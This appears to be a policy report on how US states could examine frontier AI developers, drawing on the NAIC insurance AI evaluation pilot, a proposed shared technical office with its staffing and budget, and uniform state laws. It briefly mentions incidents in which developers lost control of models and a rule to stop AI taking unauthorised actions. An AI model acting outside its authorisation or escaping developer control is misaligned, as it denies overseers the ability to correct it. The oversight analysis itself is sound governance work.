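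Version 5.0 also includes a request for an inventory that gives each model's purpose and inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. An earlier draft of the checklist in Exhibit B covered residual risk instead, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. The change makes it harder for a company that trusts its own controls to leave a dangerous model out of an inquiry.

Exhibit B covers governance, and a regulator can send it as a set of open questions or as a checklist. The open questions cover who is responsible for AI, what the board is told about it, and whether the people who test a model are independent of those who built it. They also cover how the company judges a system's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed. The checklist has 16 items on the company's procedures. Since the pilot, companies have been asked to give the document and page where each procedure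 appears, so an examiner can check the answer against the text.

Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model. The insurer gives the model's version, developer, purpose, known limitations and last test date, and explains how it tested the model before and after putting it to use. It must also disclose, as far as the law permits, any action regulators have taken over the model. But the insurer sets the criteria for what counts as high-risk, so Exhibit C omits any model the insurer ranks below that level. Examiners can use the inventory to question that ranking.

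Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, from weather to criminal convictions and facial recognition, with questions about which ones each model uses and who supplied them. This suits insurance well because a model that isn't given an applicant's race can still discriminate by using data closely correlated with it, such as a postcode.

The supplement defines a "material" financial effect as a dollar amount large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. The regulator can set that amount or ask the insurer to disclose and explain its own. A dollar threshold would be a poor filter for a frontier developer's models, because a model that could help someone make a weapon might earn little money.

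### Training and weekly meetings

The pilot's original plan, in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), called for monthly meetings among the states, but the officials met nearly every week. They compared insurers' answers, tried to avoid sending duplicate requests, and received training in data science, compliance and governance.

The NAIC has not said how long these meetings lasted. If each took an hour and each participating state sent one official, 30 weekly meetings would have taken 360 hours, or a little over two months of one person's work. Each state's share would be 30 hours, which is little work compared with learning to examine insurers' AI on its own. Nicole Crockett of Florida credited the pilot's effectiveness to the states' continued engagement and collaboration.

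The working group's public sessions added to the training. In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, urged regulators to look for evidence that controls change what a company does. For example, if monitoring reveals that a model is performing badly, the company should be able to show that it restricted the model's use or added human review. He noted that two companies can have the same written policy but very different governance in practice.

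This is good advice, and an attorney general could use it to write a better civil investigative demand. But much of the public instruction came from people whose firms rate insurers, advise them or sell them software. These people know the industry well, but they may share its assumptions about what a reasonable company should do. A pool for frontier AI would face the same problem, so it should find some of its teachers among independent evaluators.

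Training can teach examiners to recognise a vague answer, but seven months is probably too short to teach them to test a complicated model themselves, and the pilot did not try to. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC told the group in March that effective oversight needs enough expert staff, at both insurers and regulators, to review reports and follow up on risks.

### Confidentiality and the industry's objections

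Insurers wanted to know whether their answers would stay confidential. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, said his department would use the questionnaires as part of a financial analysis, which would keep the answers confidential. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said his state would rely on its powers to carry out financial or market conduct examinations.

State examination laws commonly shield examiners' working papers from public-records requests and allow regulators to share them with other states that promise the same protection. Insurance regulators therefore already have confidentiality rules that a coalition of attorneys general has to negotiate. But the protection depends on each state's law and may be weaker for a questionnaire sent outside an examination. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's guide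 for insurers, advises companies to identify the law that protects their answers before sending them.

The supplement also lets an insurer refer to information it has already given another state, and the regulator may accept that information if it is still current. A similar rule would save frontier developers and states much repeated work, provided the states could lawfully exchange the documents.

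*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) describes a joint letter of 5 December 2025 in which trade groups for life, health, property and other insurers objected to the pilot. The groups complained that regulators could choose whether to take part but companies could not, that the pilot had no fixed length and might begin before they had seen the final questions, and that regulators could penalise insurers for what they disclosed. They wanted participation to be voluntary and the answers to be used only to improve the questionnaires.

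The regulators addressed some of these concerns. They published a planned end date and surveyed the companies about their experience. Some also assured insurers that they would not use the pilot to check compliance, according to Foley & Lardner, although states could still make participation mandatory. At a trade group's suggestion, the drafters limited several questions to "material" AI systems or vendors, and version 5.0 keeps that limit.

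Regulators would have learned less from a voluntary pilot, because insurers with poor controls have the most reason to decline. The objection about penalties is more persuasive, since companies will answer untested questions more frankly if they do not fear a fine for an honest mistake. But regulators should not promise to ignore a serious breach. A sensible compromise would be to exempt only errors in answering the questionnaire.

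### What the pilot reported and the November vote

By June, the participating states had learned that insurers varied widely in how much AI they used and that some questions and definitions needed clarifying. They also called collaboration among themselves "invaluable". The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the revisions these lessons prompted, explains that new columns for types of model let a regulator limit further questions when an insurer uses only one type.

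Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the September revision as broadening the pilot's scope. Version 5.0 does explicitly classify generalised linear models as machine learning, which brings many ordinary pricing models into the inquiry, but it also makes them easy to separate from newer systems.

The NAIC's updates through August describe how the pilot worked but include little about its findings. They omit how many AI systems the insurers reported, how many hours examiners spent, and whether any state discovered a breach. The pilot therefore shows that 12 states can agree on common questions and put them to companies, but not yet that the answers helped anyone catch a harmful system. The NAIC could publish combined figures without naming any insurer, and other states would need them to judge whether the pilot was worth its cost.

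Regulators planned to publish version 5.0 for 30 days of comment in September and version 6.0 for another 14 days in October. They would then consider adopting version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting in Dallas, from 14 to 17 November. It is unclear whether they adopted it, so the supplement may not yet be settled NAIC guidance. Adoption would give the questions more authority but would not oblige any state to use them, and states can already borrow from the draft.

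In December 2026, Connecticut proposed firmer requirements, including ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Insurers would also need a way to stop AI from taking unauthorised actions.

### Licensing as the basis for examination

Insurance and payments regulators can examine companies routinely because those companies need a licence to operate. Regulators know from their licensing records which companies exist. A licensed company must usually let the regulator inspect its records and pay for the examination, and it risks losing its right to do business in the state if it does not cooperate. State tax departments do not license most of the companies they audit, but tax law gives them a similar power to inspect records.

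Most of this is missing for frontier developers. The disclosure statements and charges in New York and Illinois resemble registration, but neither state's law expressly lets the agency close a developer's business for refusing an examination. Civil investigative demands are meant for investigating possible breaches, so they are a poor basis for annual inspections.

A legislature could let an agency examine AI developers without creating a full licence. It could require registered developers to admit examiners and pay for their work, protect the working papers, and allow the agency to rely on another state's examination. New York has a head start because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks, insurers and payments firms. The department's existing examiners could teach the new office how to plan an examination and record the evidence, though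 the office would still need technologists to test a model.

Insurance regulators face the same limit on their powers. Many insurers buy their models from companies that the regulators do not license, so an examiner may have to ask the insurer about software that the insurer cannot inspect. Another NAIC working group is developing a framework for these suppliers. Its main goal is to give regulators access to third-party data and models, according to NOLHGA (2025), an association of insurance guaranty funds. Silverstein (2026), in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*, reported that suppliers would have to register, but that the group was considering industry comments that might narrow this requirement.

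That framework might eventually reach a frontier developer whose model insurers use. Even now, the answers to Exhibit C could show how many insurers depend on the same developer. No state could learn the full number alone, because each sees only the answers of the insurers it questions. The states would have to combine the answers they receive, which their confidentiality rules may make difficult.

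### How much would carry over to frontier developers

States could adapt much of the supplement for developers at little cost. California, New York and Illinois could ask for the same inventory of models, including those used only internally, with the risk of each before safeguards. They could also ask for the document and page where a developer's published safety framework covers a particular risk, and when the developer last tested for it. Standard questions would make the answers easier to compare and reveal gaps sooner.

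Examiners would still be relying on the company's own account. In Exhibit C, an insurer describes its tests, but no exhibit requires an examiner to repeat one or run the model. In this respect the pilot was less thorough than an ordinary payments examination, in which examiners check samples of real transactions. An insurance regulator could fairly easily go further by submitting applications for pairs of invented people who differ in one detail, such as their postcode, and comparing the prices.

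Frontier models are harder to test in this way. An insurer's pricing model makes a narrow type of decision, and its past decisions are on file. A frontier model can do a vast range of things, so an examiner would have to choose what to test, get access to the model without its usual safeguards, and judge whether a failure means the model lacks an ability or only that the test did not bring it out.

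Imsirovic gave the working group an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute let models use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) instead of 10 million, their performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by 59 per cent without any retraining. A developer could therefore answer every question in Exhibit C accurately, including those about the model's version and the date of its last test, and still give examiners a badly outdated picture of what the model can do. A version of the exhibit for frontier developers should at least include questions about the computing power, tools and number of attempts that each test allowed.

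The home-state system would also fit frontier AI poorly. Insurers are based all over the country, so the system spreads the work among states. But OpenAI and several of its rivals are based in California, which would have to examine most of the industry for everyone else. The payments regulators' approach is a better model, because a lead state can borrow examiners from other states and a different state can lead each time. However, regulators could build those teams because many states already employed payments examiners, and few states have anyone to lend who can test a frontier model.

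## Setting up a shared technical office

A shared technical office would employ the kinds of specialists that few states can lend to one another. US states do not appear to have set one up for technology enforcement, but some existing bodies do some of the work such an office would do. The closest equivalent is a group of state privacy regulators.

### The Consortium of Privacy Regulators

On 16 April 2025, eight regulators from seven states announced the Consortium of Privacy Regulators. They were the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined in October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy regulators memorandum of understanding on data privacy enforcement*, and Maryland joined later. Vermont became the twelfth member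 in August 2026, seven weeks after its governor signed a comprehensive privacy law (CalPrivacy's *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators* (2026)).

The founders signed a memorandum of understanding, which records shared intentions and usually creates no enforceable duties. Its goals include discussing new privacy laws and shared priorities, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *State Regulators Form Bipartisan Consortium to Collaborate on Privacy Issues*. *Eight-State Consortium of Privacy Regulators Marks Shift Toward Coordinated Enforcement*, by Skadden lawyers Ridgway, Slawe and Zivkovic, also lists regular meetings, coordinated investigations and the use of technical and legal expertise across state lines. Members coordinate enforcement only "as appropriate", so any of them can stay out of a case.

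The clearest joint action since then is a sweep that regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced in September 2025. They wrote to businesses that seemed to be ignoring Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell the user's data, and asked them to comply (CyberScoop). Only three of the seven founding states took part. The same three had run a joint consumer education campaign in January 2025, before the Consortium existed (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*), so they might have organised the sweep without it. The Consortium may have done more in private, since its members say many investigations never become public.

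The Consortium does not appear to employ anyone. At a 2026 conference, officials from member offices described hiring separately: California's attorney general had hired an AI policy technologist, Connecticut had contracted with privacy and cybersecurity consultants, and Indiana had recruited lawyers with technology backgrounds. A state without a technologist can draw on another member's, according to Perkins Coie's *State Privacy Enforcers Discuss Collaboration and Enforcement Priorities*. This works well for quick questions, but a technologist on loan answers to the office that pays the salary, and that office will want its own cases finished first.

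Privacy sweeps also need less expertise than AI examinations. To test an opt-out signal, an investigator switches it on, visits a website and records whether data still goes to advertisers. One technologist can write the test, and every Consortium member can run it. The Consortium shows that regulators from both parties can quickly agree to cooperate, with no legislation and little money, but it has not had to decide who pays for a team or whose case that team takes first.

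### NAAG's technology centre

NAAG set up its Center on Cyber and Technology in 2022 (Orrick's *NAAG establishes cyber training center* (2022)). The centre's first director, Faisal Sheikh, was a lawyer who had developed NAAG's technology training. According to NAAG, the centre trains attorney general staff, shares information, partners with universities and companies, and keeps lists of experts offices can contact. Members also get an online library and recorded courses, including a June 2025 session on generative AI and cybersecurity.

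NAAG does not say that the centre has technologists who work on cases. NAAG's website menu lists three other centres but omits this one, so it may no longer operate as a separate unit. The expert lists would still help a shared office start recruiting.

### The European Union's AI Office and scientific panel

The European Union has gone much further in concentrating expertise. Its AI Office, which the European Commission established in 2024, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models for 27 countries. It can evaluate models, demand information and impose penalties (European Commission). A shared state office would probably have none of these powers, but it would need staff with many of the same skills.

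The EU AI Office has had trouble filling senior technical posts. Euronews (2025) reported that it advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and had not filled the post by May 2025. In September 2025 that post was still vacant and the safety unit had no head, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities.

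Pay was another obstacle. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical staff at the EU AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. METR offered $200,000 to $340,000. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap but does not close it. Transformer found that at least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025.

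The British institute, which has no AI law to enforce, had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. It could pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. It also has priority access to national supercomputers, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get the computing power it needs. Money explains part of the difference, but states could copy the flexible hiring rules at little cost.

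The AI Office has still grown. In 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models had called for 100 staff there. In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 more enforcement posts over 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total, for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Even if all 40 joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people.

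A separate scientific panel gives the AI Office and national authorities access to 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Most work at universities. Each country has between one and three members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, and they can send the office formal warnings about systemic risks. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

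The panel resembles the on-call list that Stein and colleagues suggest, and states could set up a similar roster cheaply. A small office could then consult a virologist or a specialist in industrial control systems without employing one all year. But people with other full-time jobs cannot run a long investigation, so the office would also need a permanent team.

### Choosing a host

The host employs the staff, holds the money and provides the premises. States have four plausible choices.

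| Host | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One large state | Already has investigators, secure systems and legal powers | Its elections and budget cuts would affect every member, and others may suspect it of favouring its own cases |
| NAAG | Knows every attorney general's office, manages grants and takes no corporate donations | Some members have withdrawn, and the agencies that receive frontier AI reports do not belong to it |
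| Public university | Can often pay researchers above state scales, and has computing and specialists in many fields | May take research money from AI developers, and academics will want to publish |
| New non-profit | Can set its own pay and rules, with no existing loyalties | Must build everything from scratch, may depend on donors and may not qualify to receive confidential state reports |

A public university looks like the best host for the shared office, provided that it runs the office as a separate unit that takes no money from developers and publishes nothing about a case without the states' consent. It already has a payroll and computing facilities, so it could open the office sooner than a non-profit could. It may also count as a governmental body, which would allow New York's AI office to share incident reports with it. A private non-profit would probably have to work as a contractor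 for New York's office to see the same reports.

If no suitable university will accept those conditions, a non-profit would be a better host than a large state. New York or California could open an office faster, but Republican attorneys general might hesitate to send evidence to a Democratic colleague's staff, and Democratic attorneys general might hesitate if Texas were the host.

### The legal instrument

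The members could sign a memorandum like the Consortium's. Attorneys general can usually do this without asking their legislatures, which helps explain how the Consortium formed and grew so easily. But a memorandum gives a newly hired engineer little assurance that the members will still be funding the office in two years.

A service contract between each state and the office's host can set the price, the work and how evidence is handled, and either side can enforce it. But state purchasing rules may require competitive bids, and most states can commit only money that their legislatures have appropriated. A joint agency created by statute would be more durable, but every member state's legislature would have to approve it.

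The quickest arrangement that is still sound combines the first two. Members would sign one memorandum covering governance, priorities and ethics, then each sign a standard contract with the host. A state could join the memorandum first and take part in training while its lawyers worked through the purchasing rules.

### Hiring and pay

The AI Office's experience suggests that states should settle pay before other recruitment questions. If the host must use a state's civil service scales, it will offer about what Virginia proposed for its technologist, $110,000, which is less than the British institute pays. A university or non-profit host can base salaries on those at independent evaluators such as METR. It still could not match AI developers' pay, so it would have to attract people who care about the work or want experience of it.

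Higher pay creates a political problem. A senior evaluator paid $300,000 might earn more than the attorney general who relies on the evaluator's findings, and legislators will notice. At the start, the members should publish the salary bands and the pay comparisons used to set them, since they will have to defend them anyway.

One-year contracts let members shrink the office easily, but good engineers with other offers have little reason to accept them. Permanent posts attract steadier staff, though their technical knowledge may soon be out of date. Three-year terms, renewable once, would match the six-year limit in Brussels and give new staff enough security to move. The host should also be able to make offers within weeks and hire foreign nationals, subject to security checks for the most sensitive files.

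### Handling another state's evidence

When California obtains a developer's documents through a civil investigative demand, its law limits who may read them, and an employee of a shared office has no automatic right to. California could appoint the employee as a temporary investigator, or hire the office as a consultant under a confidentiality agreement. Appointing the employee gives clearer authority and keeps the work under California's direction, but every state would need to repeat the paperwork. Hiring the office is simpler, although some investigation statutes may not let consultants see all the documents.

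The frontier AI laws seem to allow either method. The Illinois text restricts reports on a developer's internal use of models to personnel with "a specific need to know", and New York's restricts them to personnel "authorized to know the information". Neither phrase clearly excludes a specialist the state has formally appointed, but each state should get a written legal opinion before giving such a specialist access to the reports.

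Reusing evidence across states is a harder problem. Suppose an engineer learns from California's evidence that a developer skipped a test, and Tennessee then asks the same engineer about the same model. The engineer may have no right to use California's evidence to answer. If each state must start again, the pool loses most of its savings. States should therefore ask the company, when it first produces documents, to let other named members use them. The company would have some reason to accept, since it could then answer one demand instead of several.

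Without that consent, the office can still reuse its own test software and general methods. It should keep these apart from case facts, which belong to the state that obtained them. The New York State Senate's text exempts incident reports from New York's public-records law when the office passes them to another governmental body, but it cannot exempt them from another state's law. The state that obtained the documents should therefore keep them on its own system, as a lead state can in a coalition, and give the engineer remote access.

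If a case reaches court, the developer's lawyers will look for times when the office judged a similar model differently. So from the start, the office needs to record its methods and the reasons for each judgement, even in cases that seem unlikely to go to trial.

### Choosing among members' requests

A team of 15 will receive more requests than it can handle. If 11 of the 15 are technical staff and each spends ten months a year on members' work, the office has 110 person-months a year. By the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, it could judge developers' evidence on between five and 36 models a year. If it ran a full set of evaluations itself, it could cover at most two models a year and might not finish one.

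A shared AI office could rank requests by the severity of the breach and the actual or potential harm, as the Global CBPR Forum's *Global CAPE 2023* (2023) calls for in its cooperation arrangement among privacy enforcers in several countries. It could also consider court deadlines, how many members would use the finding, and whether someone else could supply it. These criteria are a better starting point than first come, first served, which is the simplest rule and the hardest to manipulate but would let a minor advertising case delay work on a dangerous model. They are also better than letting the largest contributors choose, which would encourage them to pay but turn the office into their contractor.

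The office could divide its time as follows:

- 55 person-months for reviewing the documents that developers must file under the frontier AI laws.
- 38 person-months for members' requests, including a guaranteed 40 hours for each member to use on drafting demands or reading answers.
- 17 person-months for emergencies.

With 20 members, the guaranteed hours would use five of the 38 person-months. A small state would get some staff time for its money every year, even if none of its cases ranked highly.

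The technical director should rank requests against published criteria, and a bipartisan board should be able to overrule the ranking by a two-thirds vote. No state should be able to veto work on a company based there. If a group of Republican attorneys general and a group of Democratic attorneys general asked about the same model, the office could answer the technical question once and give both groups the same finding, as far as confidentiality allowed.

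### Conflicts of interest and later employment

Some recruits may still own shares in a developer they used to work for. The EU's scientific panel excludes anyone employed by or under contract with an AI provider during their term, and publishes members' declarations of interest (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*). Illinois similarly bars private auditors and the developers they audit from having a financial interest in each other.

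A shared office should adopt both rules for its staff and its roster of outside experts. New staff would also have to sell any shares in developers and stay away from matters involving a former employer for two years. The two-year restriction is a real drawback in an industry with so few companies, because an engineer who spent five years at OpenAI may be the person best able to understand its files. The office could let that engineer explain OpenAI's general methods to colleagues while someone else judged the evidence.

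Rules on later employment are harder to set. An examiner who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it, but a long ban on such jobs would put off the people the office most needs. A ban in an ordinary employment contract might also be unenforceable in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining another company. A narrower rule is more likely to work. Former staff could join a developer, but they could never work on a matter they had handled for the states or disclose what they had learned from it, and for a year they could not represent the developer before any member. Members could write the most important restrictions into statute.

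### A sample budget

The salaries below fall mostly within METR's range, and benefits are calculated at Virginia's rate of 33 per cent. The other costs are assumptions that a planning team should replace with quotations.

| Annual cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| 11 technical staff, averaging about $253,000 | $2,780,000 |
| Two lawyers, an evidence manager and an operations manager | $560,000 |
| Benefits | $1,102,000 |
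| Computing and access to models | $1,500,000 |
| Secure rooms and systems | $700,000 |
| Outside specialists | $600,000 |
| Travel, training, insurance and financial audit | $350,000 |
| Reserve | $408,000 |
| **Total** | **$8,000,000** |

Computing is the least certain cost, because the office could spend far more if it tried to repeat developers' tests than if it only read the results.

| Annual income | Basis | Amount |
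|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | $2 million each from New York and Illinois | $4,000,000 |
| Settlement money | Transfers from past cases | $2,500,000 |
| Member dues | Five large states at $150,000 and 15 smaller ones at $50,000 | $1,500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$8,000,000** |

Developer fees have the strongest case in principle, because the companies that create the need for oversight would pay for it. The fees are also compulsory, so a developer could not respond to an unwelcome finding by withholding money. New York may charge large developers for the direct and indirect costs of administering its Act, and Illinois may charge them for the estimated cost of administering its own, plus any shortfall from earlier years. Neither law sets an amount or explains whether the "pro rata" shares are equal or depend on revenue. If eight companies paid equal shares, each would owe $250,000 to each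 state. The combined $500,000 would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company just over the threshold.

The wording limits what the fees can pay for. New York could reasonably use them to have the shared office review safety frameworks and incident reports filed under its Act, but it could not charge developers for Tennessee's consumer protection case. The budget therefore draws half its income from fees and reserves half the technical staff's time for the frontier AI laws. Staff would need to keep timesheets to prove that the share of time spent on those laws matched the share of income from fees. Both states would also have to confirm that they can spend the fees on an outside body. Illinois might contribute less in 2027, since its framework and audit duties start a year later.

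Settlements can bring in a lot of money, but at irregular intervals. A tenth of one per cent of Meta's guaranteed $12 billion, or $12 million, would cover this part of the budget for almost five years. But many legislatures control how their states spend such money, and a settlement may restrict it further. In Illinois, penalties under the frontier AI law go to a fund that also receives money from the attorney general's consumer protection and corporate cases (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). An office that relied on settlements for its basic costs would also have a reason to favour cases likely to produce large payments. Members should put the money into a reserve when it arrives and release a fixed amount each year.

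Dues are the steadiest source and give every member a stake, though they are the first thing a state will cut in a bad year. A small state would pay $50,000, about a third of what Virginia's single technologist would cost. If the developer fees disappeared, the 20 members would have to pay $275,000 each on average to keep the whole team, nearly twice the cost of that technologist. Many would probably leave. Before they hire anyone, the members should agree to fall back in that case on a smaller team that dues and the reserve could support.

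### An office without voters

A fair objection to a shared technical office is that nobody elects it. The judgement of an engineer at a university in another state could shape an Ohio case, and Ohio voters could not remove that engineer as they can their attorney general. Because the office would have members from both parties, it might also be hard to tell which official was responsible for a mistake.

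Legal power would stay with elected officials and the agencies that answer to them. The shared office would advise an attorney general, who would decide what to do and explain that decision to voters. The office would not issue demands, sue or impose penalties. States already rely on outside experts for advice, and a standing office with published rules would be easier to supervise than a consultant hired for one case.

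That answer is incomplete because an attorney general with no technical staff can hardly reject the office's advice. Expert findings may decide a case in practice even if the lawyers sign every document. Each finding should therefore state its evidence and uncertainties in terms a lawyer can question, and members should be able to pay for a second opinion from an expert on the outside roster. Some distance from voters is also useful, since test results should not depend on elections.

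Legislators also need a way to ask questions. The 2026 staffing figures for the EU's AI Office became public because a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the office had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, and a commissioner had to reply. A shared state office should have to answer questions from every member state's legislature. New York must report each year on its frontier AI law starting in 2028, and Illinois starting in 2029. The shared office could add to these reports its spending, the requests it refused, its staff's declared interests and the number of findings that courts rejected. Its founding agreement could also expire after five years, so that each attorney general would have to decide publicly whether to renew it.

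## Matching state laws and interstate compacts

Attorneys general can form a coalition or share an expert without asking their legislatures. Matching laws and interstate compacts are slower because the legislature of every participating state must approve them. But a statute can, for example, exempt another state's evidence from public-records requests or let one state's investigators call on another state's courts, which an agreement among officials cannot do.

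### How the Uniform Law Commission writes a text

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC), founded in 1892, is the best-known source of uniform laws. The states appoint its commissioners, more than 300 lawyers who work without pay. The ULC can only propose laws. It calls a text "uniform" if it wants every state to use the same words, and "model" if states can adapt it more freely.

The Virginia Commissioners' *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026) describes how the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) drafts uniform state laws. Anyone can suggest a subject. If it looks promising, a study committee considers whether states need a law and would pass one, and the ULC's executive committee then decides whether to start drafting. A drafting committee works with a reporter, usually a law professor. Advisers from the American Bar Association and observers from interested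 groups can join the discussion but not vote. Most drafts take four two-day meetings. The full commission then debates the draft at its annual meeting in July, generally in two different years, before each state casts one vote. The draft needs a majority of those votes, and at least 20, to be approved.

The ULC's bylaws require at least two years of drafting, and the study comes before that. If the ULC appointed a study committee on frontier AI in early 2027 and the committee took a year, the commission probably could not approve a text before July 2030. Most legislatures would first see it in January 2031.

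The process is cheap for the states. The ULC's budget for fiscal year 2026 is about $5.2 million. Virginia's dues are $73,620, half the cost of the one technologist in the state's proposed enforcement unit. The Virginia commissioners value members' donated time at $1 million to $2 million per project.

None of the ULC's current projects deals with frontier developers. The Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* lists a committee on state governments' use of AI. The ULC formed it in September 2023 to consider procurement, audits, bias and related matters, according to CDIA, a trade association for consumer-data companies. Three years later, it is still at the study stage. Another committee is studying the privacy of data from people's brains. A drafting project on pornographic deepfakes is inactive, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees*. The seven committees that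 the ULC announced in February 2026 cover subjects such as forged property deeds and pet custody after divorce (Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026)). In July, the ULC approved four acts, on trusts, Native American child welfare, military families' occupational licences and gifts to minors (Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026)).

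The project most likely to affect AI investigations is an update to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, because the frontier laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Fifty-two jurisdictions have adopted the act, but the ULC has not updated it in 40 years (Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025)). It is hard to change a text that so many legislatures have passed, which is a serious drawback for a law about AI.

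### Why some texts spread and others fail

The ULC's greatest success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, bank payments and secured loans. The ULC and the American Law Institute took 10 years to draft it, and states took another 14 to enact it nationwide. Businesses that traded across state lines wanted the same rules everywhere, and few legislators had strong reasons to prefer their own.

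No jurisdiction had adopted the ULC's data privacy act by December 2022, according to Georgetown Law Technology Review's *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act*. The ULC began work in 2019 and approved the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021 by 52 votes to one, with Maine opposed (Troutman Pepper's *A Step Toward a Uniform State Privacy Law* (2021)). Legislators introduced it in the District of Columbia, Nebraska and Oklahoma. According to a letter accompanying the D.C. Council's *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act of 2021* (2021), attorneys general were expected to coordinate enforcement against companies active in several states.

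Critics objected that the Uniform Law Commission's (ULC) privacy bill would not let people make a company delete their data or stop selling it. The timing was also poor, because California, Virginia and Colorado had already passed differing privacy laws. Schroeder (2022), in *The Uniform Law Commission's "Privacy Bill" Fails to Protect Privacy*, complained that the bill would deepen the split among the states. Nebraska and Oklahoma have since enacted privacy laws other than the ULC's.

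State laws became fairly uniform anyway, because states copied each other. In *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, Francis (2025) compares 19 comprehensive privacy laws, 18 of which follow the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington never passed because legislators disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. Virginia enacted a version, other states improved on it, and industry lobbyists promoted it. Four more states adopted comprehensive laws in 2026, bringing the total to 24 if Florida's narrower law is included (Byte Back (2026)). But copied laws diverge over time. Nine states amended theirs in 2025 alone, and Francis describes the shared framework as increasingly fragmented.

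The ULC did much better with a narrower text. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government, but state attorneys general cannot see the filing unless the companies agree. Under the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act, which the ULC approved in July 2024, a company must also send a copy to the attorney general of any enacting state where it has its main office or substantial sales. Washington and Colorado passed versions within a year, and California followed in February 2026 (Claassen, Dulani and colleagues, *California Becomes Third State to Adopt Baby HSR Act*, 2026). By March, legislators in at least six other jurisdictions had introduced the act, according to Mayer Brown's *State Pre-Merger Notification Legislation Tracker* (2026).

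The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' 2023 model bulletin on AI explains how insurers should comply with existing laws, so a state's insurance commissioner can issue it without a legislative vote. About half the states had adopted it by 2025. Attorneys general could publish joint guidance on AI in the same way, but that guidance could not create a new duty, such as reporting incidents.

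| Text | Approved or first enacted | What states did next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code | After 10 years of drafting | Enacted it across the country over 14 years |
| Uniform Personal Data Protection Act | July 2021 | None had enacted it by December 2025 |
| NAIC model bulletin on AI | December 2023 | About half issued it by 2025, without legislation |
| Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act | July 2024 | Three enacted it by February 2026 |
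| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Two more enacted close copies by July 2026 |

The privacy act's failure suggests that the ULC would struggle to persuade states to adopt a complete frontier AI law, because three states already have their own. It could do more good with a short act that fills a gap in the existing laws, as the merger act did.

### How the three frontier laws came to match

California, New York and Illinois enacted near-identical laws in just over nine months, less than half the minimum time the ULC allows for drafting alone. New York's original bill differed markedly from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, but the amending bill that Governor Hochul had insisted on took only from January to March 2026 to become law. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", meaning California's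 influence on other states' laws.

Illinois then copied the common text and added the audit requirement that advocates had failed to get into the other two laws (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). In 2026 the lawmakers behind the three laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, wrote jointly to AI companies, asking them to agree on a slower pace of development with outside verification (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

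States can copy a law quickly because nobody reopens the argument about each definition, but they also copy its mistakes. Three states have now enacted a definition of a critical safety incident that did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. If California alone corrects it, the laws will no longer match. The three sponsors could prevent this by agreeing on one amendment and introducing it in all three legislatures in the same session.

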